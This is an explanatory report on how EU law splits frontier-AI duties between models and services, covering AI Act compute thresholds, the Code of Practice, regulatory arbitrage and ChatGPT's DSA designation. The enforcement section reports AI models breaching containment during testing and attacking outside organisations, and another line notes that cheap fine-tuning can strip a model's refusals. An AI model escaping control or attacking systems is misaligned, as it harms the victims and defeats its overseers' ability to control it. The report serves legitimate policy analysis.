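# Model-level and deployment-level duties for frontier AI, and the gaps between them

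## One model, several products: the terms needed

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model usually reaches people in several forms: as a chatbot under the developer's own name, as a feature of a search engine, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have begun to place safety and transparency duties on the companies involved. Some of these duties depend on the model, for instance on how much computation was used to train it, while others depend on the product around the model or on how many people use that product. A developer's duties can therefore change with the form in which it offers the same model,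 and the developer might choose the form with that in mind.

### Model, system and service

A model is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input to compute an output. An AI system is a working product that contains a model. Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only with further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent usually has an interface, so it is a system, and it usually contains a general-purpose model.

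Separating the model from the rest of a real product takes more work. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model". They propose that a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The architecture also counts, since parameters compute nothing without it. This test excludes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation) and the documents that a retrieval tool fetches while the product is running. It includes a small trained adapter that adjusts the original weights. Safety filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words is not part of the model, but many filters are trained classifiers with parameters of their own, and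 the paper counts filters as part of the model "in some cases" while elsewhere treating them as system components.

Companies do not use terms consistently either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

The distinction has already mattered in a criminal trial. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write such text and that their app only exposed that ability. The developers had not altered the model, but according to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at how they had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. The developers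 have appealed.

A service is what people reach online, such as a search engine, a social network or a chatbot's website and app. One service can contain several AI systems and much that is not AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, regulates at the level of services. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) defends regulating AI at this level too. He groups chatbots with search engines and social media because in all of them a few companies use algorithms to shape what the public reads, and he concludes that the DSA suits generative AI's role as a medium better than the AI Act does.

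A remedy at one level can leave a problem at another unsolved. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, partly because OpenAI had used personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data in the model.

### What the developer controls in each route

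A developer controls nearly everything about its own chatbot. It trains the model, writes the system prompt, picks the tools, sets the filters, designs the interface and decides who may open an account. It also holds the records of what users do.

The operator of a search engine decides which queries go to the model, which web pages the model receives with each query, and where the answer appears on the results page. If the model's developer owns the search engine, it controls all of this as well as the model. If another company owns the search engine, the developer controls the model and whatever their contract provides, and the search company controls the rest.

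When a developer offers a model over an API, the customer builds the system. The customer writes the system prompt, decides whether to add tools or filters, and finds the users. The developer still runs the model on its own servers, which gives it more control than a company that has released its weights for download. It can refuse requests, filter outputs or cut a customer off. Many developers say they monitor what their customers do, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). But the requests they see may reveal little about the apps that sent them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adopts the term "accountability horizon" for this limit, where a company in the chain can see little beyond its contractual partners.

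*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model's developer generally has the technical expertise and the money, while the firm that builds or uses the system knows the setting in which it runs. It therefore places some safeguards with the developer. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better when done once, in the model, than separately in every app. For other risks, the user knows most about the consequences of a failure but may know least about how the model fails, so *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete information. An investigator can't always sort out responsibility afterwards either. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that once someone has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data) or integrated it into a larger application, nobody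 can cleanly separate the contributions to see who caused which behaviour.

### What can trigger a duty

A law needs a trigger, meaning a fact that makes a duty apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the main dispute as between regulating models and regulating their uses, and argue for regulating large developers as companies instead. These three triggers, together with those from platform law, make five.

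| Trigger | What an authority looks at | What a developer can still change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training the model | Very little |
| Developer size | The company's revenue or spending | Corporate structure |
| Purpose | What the provider intends the product for | The product's design and its stated purpose |
| Kind of service | Whether it is, say, a search engine or a social platform | How people reach the model |
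| Number of users | Monthly users of one service | How users are spread across services |

Model-level duties depend on training compute and developer size, and they apply to the model or its developer whatever the product. Deployment-level duties depend on how someone offers the model, specifically its purpose, the kind of service and the number of users.

One model can meet some of these triggers and miss others because some measure the model and others measure a service built on it. Compute is a property of the model, so it is the same in every product that uses the model. The DSA's threshold for a "very large" service, 45 million average monthly users in the EU, applies to each service separately. A model that reaches a large public through many small apps can therefore exceed a compute threshold while every app stays well below the user threshold. A service can also exceed the user threshold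 while running on a model below the compute threshold. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, worry that a compute threshold overlooks smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catches heavily trained models that society hardly uses. They describe the AI Act as addressing "vertical" spread, from a model to the products that others build on it, and the DSA as addressing "horizontal" spread among users.

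The amount of compute used to train a model is hard to relabel after training, but a developer can plan around a compute threshold beforehand. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a compute threshold alone is unlikely to work for long, partly because new methods may need less compute and partly because strict duties tied to compute would change developers' incentives.

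### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing the legal form of an activity to reduce duties while its substance stays the same. The idea comes from finance, where the law professor Frank Partnoy defined it in 1997 as financial deals designed specifically to save or make money from differences between legal rules. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives the example of a financial institution that owns a share worth $100. The rules make it hold extra capital at a cost of 1%, so the position costs $101. A derivative, a contract whose value follows the share's, puts the institution in the same economic position but carries a charge of only 0.5%, so it costs $100.50. In ordinary arbitrage, traders close a price gap between equivalent goods by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, but this 50-cent gap lasts as long as the two rules differ.

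Legal scholars distinguish two varieties. In jurisdictional arbitrage a company moves an activity under another country's law. In categorical arbitrage it stays where it is and moves the activity into another legal category. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts how the internet radio company Pandora bought a terrestrial radio station so as to qualify for lower music royalties. Offering one AI model as a different kind of product would be categorical arbitrage too, if it met the following tests:

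1. **Same substance.** The two forms do much the same for the people who use them and carry much the same risk.
2. **Different duty.** The law demands more of one form than of the other.
3. **A choice the developer controls.** The developer can decide which form to use.
4. **A gain from choosing.** The saving in duties is worth more than the change of form costs.

A banking case from before the 2008 financial crisis meets all four. Banks set up separate vehicles, known as conduits, which bought long-term assets with short-term debt that the banks guaranteed. Under American rules, a guarantee against losses on the assets required as much capital as holding the assets directly. A "liquidity" guarantee, which obliged the bank to pay only if the assets were not in default, required 90% less. So banks wrote liquidity guarantees and defined default so that the debt nearly always fell due before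 the assets counted as in default, which left the banks with the risk but a lower capital requirement. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that investors with these guarantees got all their money back when the conduits collapsed. The banks bore most of the losses, which the study puts at $68 billion to $204 billion.

The same-substance test is the difficult one for AI. A share and a matching derivative pay out the same money, which anyone can check. But two products with the same weights may behave quite differently because their system prompts, retrieved documents and filters differ, and the AlienChat verdict depended on such differences. Showing that two products contain the same model is therefore not enough to show that they are the same activity in two legal forms.

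Arbitrage also differs from a gap in the law. If no rule covers a harm in any product, a developer gains nothing by switching products, and the different-duty test fails. A gap calls for a new duty, but for arbitrage it may be enough to bring two existing duties closer together or to limit how much a developer can save by choosing the cheaper form. Bank regulators set such a limit when they found banks choosing favourable assumptions in their risk calculations. Under the Basel 3.1 rules, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recounts, a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot count for less than 72.5% of the standard formula's result.

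Ordinary product decisions are harder to separate from arbitrage. A developer may put its model into a search engine because people ask questions there, and have lighter duties as a result. The choice was commercial if the developer would have made it even with equal duties. Nobody can observe that directly, but Acharya and colleagues show how to look for indirect signs. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, made more use of the capital-saving guarantees and no more use of the other kinds. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the capital saving, sponsored no conduits.

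In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) catalogue ways firms might get round the AI Act, but they found little documentation of anyone doing so. Their examples are mostly hypotheses supported by precedents from other industries. A company might present a product for schools as a general-purpose model with education among its many uses. A firm might steer someone else's system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it can deny having made a substantial modification. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* adds that a developer might set up a separate subsidiary to fine-tune its model. These examples fit the prediction in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) that firms under risk-based rules will shift functions across organisational boundaries and push risk onto customers.

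Yew and colleagues count conduct as arbitrage only if it obeys the letter of the law, is economically rational and runs against the law's intent. The four tests leave out intent because legislators sometimes want firms to move into a more lightly regulated category, as with exemptions meant to encourage open-source software. Intent is relevant to the separate question of whether a particular case of arbitrage is objectionable.

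Pollman gives two reasons to expect less arbitrage than the differences between laws would allow. Public disapproval can hurt a company that pursues an aggressive legal strategy, and a company that moves an activity to escape one rule becomes subject to all the other rules that apply in the new place. Both drawbacks count against the gain in the fourth test.

### Developer D and model M

An invented case makes it possible to compare the laws on equal terms. Developer D has trained a general-purpose model, M, with 2×10^26 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). M reaches people in the EU in three ways:

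- D's own chatbot runs on M and has 100 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 40 million use its web search feature.
- A search engine with 200 million EU users embeds M.
- Fifty companies pay for access to M through D's API, and each runs an app with 2 million EU users.

If no one uses more than one of the apps, the apps together reach 100 million people, as many as the chatbot. All the products use the same weights. The case leaves open who owns the search engine and what the fifty apps are for.

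Several kinds of evidence bear on whether D could gain from its choice of form and whether that gain would be a problem. Legal texts show which duties attach to each form, but not whether authorities enforce them. Game-theoretic models, which treat developers and their customers as players with stated payoffs, can show when a rule gives someone a reason to shift work or risk to another company, but not that anyone has done so. The best evidence for the same-substance test comes from sending the same requests to one model through different products and comparing the answers. Company disclosures reveal user numbers and safeguards that outsiders could not otherwise see, but the companies write them and often choose the categories. The few enforcement cases so far show how regulators and courts classify real products when a company has reason to argue for another classification.

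## Duties attached to the model: the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in a separate chapter from its rules on AI systems. Articles 51 and 52 set out which models carry systemic risk. Article 53 lists the duties of every provider, Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative within the EU, and Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

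### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

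The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose, because it does only one job, and a versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose. Model M was trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, two thousand times the threshold.

The guidelines also treat everything from the large pre-training run onward as one model, including any later changes the provider makes or has someone else make on its behalf. D therefore can't obtain a new, unclassified model by fine-tuning M. Having a subsidiary fine-tune M for D would probably not achieve this either, though *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* raised that possibility.

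The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them should expect to defend its reading of the Act.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

A GPAI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and there is no agreed test for it. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Recital 111, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. It excludes the computation a product uses to answer queries, even though some models perform much better when they can reason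 for longer.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed challenge does not delay them. This option matters more as frontier models improve, because the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it, and a model just above it may be well behind the best.

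The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, some of which concern distribution. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end users is another criterion. D has only fifty API customers, although their apps reach 100 million people. This makes no difference for M, because its compute already puts it in the class. For a smaller model sold in the same way, the Commission would have to rely on criteria other than the number of business users. The number of registered end users might not include the people who use the apps, since they may be registered with the app companies and not with the developer.

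### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

Article 3(65) contains three elements:

- **Capabilities.** The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models.
- **Impact.** It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
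- **Spread.** It can propagate at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it.

The capabilities element of the definition excludes the most risks. Suppose an app built on M gives people bad advice about their medication. If a much weaker model would have given the same advice, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people use the app. The risk from help with designing a pathogen would be specific to those capabilities if only the strongest models could provide that help. The DSA also uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to listed kinds of harm from a very large service, without any link to capabilities.

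The definition lists reach as only one of two possible sources of impact, so a model with few users can still carry systemic risk if a handful of them could do enough damage with it. The compute threshold puts M in the class, and the definition then limits which risks D has to look for.

### What a provider owes

| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
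|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider does not charge for it and publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and use. The reasoning is that openness already provides much of the transparency that the documents would. Since the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, D would have the same duties for M even if it released the weights.

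The main link in this chapter between the model and other companies' products is the information for downstream providers. Article 53(1)(b) requires D to give its API customers enough information to understand what M can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. According to the European Commission, this covers the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical specifications, the instructions and tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. D must provide this information without waiting for a request, although it may protect trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't require an API customer to tell D what its app is for, who uses it or which filters it has switched off, so what D can see remains limited.

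Article 55 adds four duties for M. D must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. D must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The risks D must assess include those that stem from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. D therefore remains responsible after a customer puts M into an app, but only for risks that meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

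### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail on how to comply is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it assesses systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. For each model, it then works out how the model's capabilities could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or delay, restrict or withdraw the model. It reports all this to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. It must usually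 also let independent evaluators test the model. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model helps someone to make or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
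- **Cyber offence:** the model makes sophisticated or large-scale cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who take important decisions.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories should still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model can do. An evaluator who tests a model without tools may miss what it can do as an agent with a web browser. Several of the Code's suggested safeguards also work outside the model's weights, such as filtering inputs and outputs or giving new users access in stages. A signatory that runs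 its own products on the model should use those products to monitor the model.

So under the Code, products matter mainly as evidence about the model. D would test M with the kinds of tools and instructions that customers are likely to add, but would not have to test each of the fifty apps. If one app has a badly written system prompt, the Code will help only when the resulting harm is a systemic risk.

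Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, although some legal scholars have written that it does. Such a presumption means that an authority must treat a company as compliant until the authority shows otherwise. Article 53(4) grants it to companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical specification from one of the EU's official standards bodies. Until such a standard exists, companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in Recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the Code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes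 the result.

Signing the Code still has practical value. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses that argument case by case. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### When a model reaches the market, and who its provider is

The duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market. The European Commission reads this as the first time the model becomes available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. According to Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product has also placed the model on the market. D's chatbot, the search engine or the API would therefore each trigger the duties for M on its own. Once the duties apply, opening or closing another of these products does not change the model-level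 duties.

D is the provider of M in all three cases because it developed M and supplies it under its own name. If another company owns the search engine, that company is the downstream provider of an AI system, and D is still the provider of the model. If the search company had instead commissioned the model from D and put it on the market under its own brand, the search company would be the model's provider, because the Act treats a company that "has a general-purpose AI model developed" in this way as the provider.

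A developer can also try to stay out of the EU by making its model available only elsewhere. If another firm then builds the model into a product for the EU, the model reaches the EU market at that point, and the original developer is normally the provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an unofficial guide, if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the duties pass to the downstream firm.

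This rule protects a developer from duties in a market it has declined to enter. But it can leave an app company that has only API access with the full set of duties for a frontier model, including adversarial testing and securing the hardware. Such a company could hardly comply, so in practice the rule comes close to a ban on using the model in EU products. D could not rely on the rule for M while running a chatbot with 100 million EU users.

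### Models that stay inside the company

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only internally, does not need it to provide a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights by using it. A retailer's model for drafting staff newsletters would qualify, but a bank's model for deciding on loans would not, even if customers never used it directly.

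The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but its next sentence excludes models used before their market launch solely for research, development and prototyping. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing activity before a model reaches the market, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. The quoted words therefore don't cover every frontier model that its developer keeps entirely to itself. Suppose D had a stronger model, and its engineers used it to write the code for D's products. D could call this development work. The Commission could answer that D needs the model to provide its services, in which case the model would already be on the market. The Court of Justice would have to decide.

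### The one-third rule

Companies often fine-tune other companies' models, and the guidelines are meant to spare most of them the duties of a model provider. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if its changes are significant. The indicative threshold is that the changes used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For M, that is 2×10^26 ÷ 3, or about 6.7×10^25 FLOP.

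A new model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A company could use six times that much computation to modify M without becoming a provider, and this limit is higher the more computation was used to train M.

The unofficial guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu appears to contradict this, since it gives the threshold for models with systemic risk as one third of 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the modifier uses that figure only if it neither knows nor can estimate the original model's actual compute. Otherwise, the threshold is one third of that compute.

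| Situation | Compute needed | Share of M's compute |
|---|---|---|
| A new model normally counts as general-purpose | 10^23 FLOP | 1/2,000 |
| A modifier of M becomes a provider, M's compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 1/60 |
| The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in a new model | 10^25 FLOP | 1/20 |
| A modifier of M becomes a provider, M's compute known | 6.7×10^25 FLOP | 1/3 |

The generous reading is correct only if the modifier can find out or estimate how much compute D used. Otherwise, the line is twenty times lower, which puts it below the threshold for a new model. The modifier has some reason to make the estimate, because knowing the figure relieves it of duties.

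Little ordinary fine-tuning will reach either threshold. Suppose M has a trillion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 6×10^21 FLOP. That is about 11,000 times less than the higher threshold and more than 500 times less than the lower one, but it is more than enough to remove a model's trained refusals. The rule measures the compute used in the modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

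The Commission's ability to act against a small but dangerous modification depends on how strictly the one-third threshold is read. A law-firm blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), describes a case-by-case test of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, with a presumption that begins at one third. Under that test, a modifier below the threshold might still be a provider. In the European Commission's own, more categorical summary, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one third. A company planning a modification would reasonably rely on the Commission's summary, though neither text is binding. A modifier that passes the threshold mainly has to document its own changes and the new training data, not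 the whole model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can also take a model off the market. When journalists asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

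So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers in the EU. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, gives the best available count of recipients, more than thirty, and reports one set of questions on safety and another on copyright and transparency. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. An API customer that receives inadequate information about a model can now report the developer.

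The first serious dispute concerns models that escaped during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

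OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they have since changed in their risk assessment and security.

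Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches these incidents, because they happened during testing and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory and is a poor fit for an escape from a closed test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives this some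 support, since it covers risks from a model's development. The exemption would also arguably not apply if a company was testing a new version of a model already on the market, because the guidelines treat versions built on the same pre-training run as one model. That argument fails for a wholly new model, and the exemption then looks much stronger.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, such as those about training compute, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. An understated compute figure could keep a model out of the systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated it by another route.

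## Duties attached to the service: the Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

A company's duties for a model under the AI Act's model chapter stay the same however many products it runs. The Digital Services Act has no category for models. A company's duties under that act depend on what its service does for users and how many users it has.

### The categories of service

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry, store or find information for other people. Article 3(g) lists three kinds. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, passes information along. A caching service stores it briefly to speed up delivery, and a hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request.

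Under Article 3(i), an online platform is a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at the user's request, as social networks and marketplaces do. According to Recital 14, disseminating information to the public means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people without the user having to approve each one, whether or not anyone actually views it.

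Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format". The results can therefore be a paragraph of prose instead of a list of links.

| Category | What the service does | Familiar example | Part of ChatGPT that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores what users provide, at their request | Cloud storage | Saved prompts and uploaded files |
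| Online platform | Hosts, and also disseminates to the public | Social network | Customised chatbots that users publish |
| Online search engine | Searches the web and returns results | Google Search | Answers based on a web search |

The Digital Services Act doesn't make clear which of its three kinds of intermediary a search engine is. Article 3(j) calls search engines intermediary services, but Article 3(g), which defines the three kinds, doesn't mention them. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list them separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text left this out. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) concludes that search engines are hosting services, because they store users' queries to personalise results and target advertising. Article 6 would then protect a search company from liability for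 illegal material that its users have stored, provided that the company doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly once it does.

The DSA places fairly light duties on ordinary services, and OpenAI already performs several of them. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names a contact point for authorities under Article 11 and links to a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16. Article 16 binds only hosting services, so OpenAI may accept that some of ChatGPT is hosting, or it may offer the form as a precaution.

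The heaviest duties begin at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months. Once a service reaches the threshold, the Commission can designate it as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE), and the company then has four months to comply. The Commission can end the designation if the service stays below 45 million for a year.

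The Digital Services Act defines active users differently for online platforms and search engines. Under Article 3(p), a platform's active users are the people who ask it to host something or who see what it hosts. Under Article 3(q), a search engine's active users are those who submit a query and see "information indexed and presented" on its interface.

### What a very large service owes

| Article | Duty |
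|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to affect them critically |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling |
| 39 | Publish a searchable repository of advertisements |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to vetted researchers |

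Article 34 lists the systemic risks in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors, physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The risks can come from the design or functioning of the service and its "related systems", or from how people use it. They do not have to come from an advanced capability, so bad medication advice from a very large service can count as a risk to public health under the Digital Services Act, even though the AI Act's definition leaves it out.

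The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites two estimates of the annual cost of compliance for a single large platform. The research arm of CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates $150 million, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimates €260 million. Neither estimate is for a chatbot, but if they are even roughly right, a developer near the threshold could save a good deal by staying below it.

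Some of the duties assume a service that ranks other people's posts or pages, so they fit a chatbot awkwardly. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, discusses two of them. When ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm selects sources, but the user sees one blended answer and can't easily tell what the algorithm put first. To provide the option without profiling, OpenAI could let users switch off the memory that carries information between conversations. But within a single conversation, someone may reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion, and the chatbot will use all of it in later answers. It is unclear under Article 38 whether that is profiling.

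OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. Article 39 requires the repository to include the main parameters for targeting "particular groups" of users. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the hints published because they would show whether a company can ask for its ads to be shown to someone describing symptoms. She thinks OpenAI might object that a hint selects a topic, not a group of people.

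The duty to assess risks before launching a feature may not cover model updates. An update could change every answer the service gives, but it is not obvious whether it counts as a new "functionality" under Article 34. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, generative AI products change faster than established platforms, through model updates as well as new features, and there is little guidance on how to assess them.

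Article 40 benefits outside researchers most. Vetted researchers can request internal data about systemic risks, and others can use whatever is publicly accessible on the interface. Public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using vetted access to study generative AI in a conventional search engine. It is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews reduce media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

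### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. It has since published these averages for the feature's monthly users in the EU:

| Period ending | Average monthly users |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures are in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest is on OpenAI's help page. All of them count only the ChatGPT users who used its search features. OpenAI compiles the figures itself.

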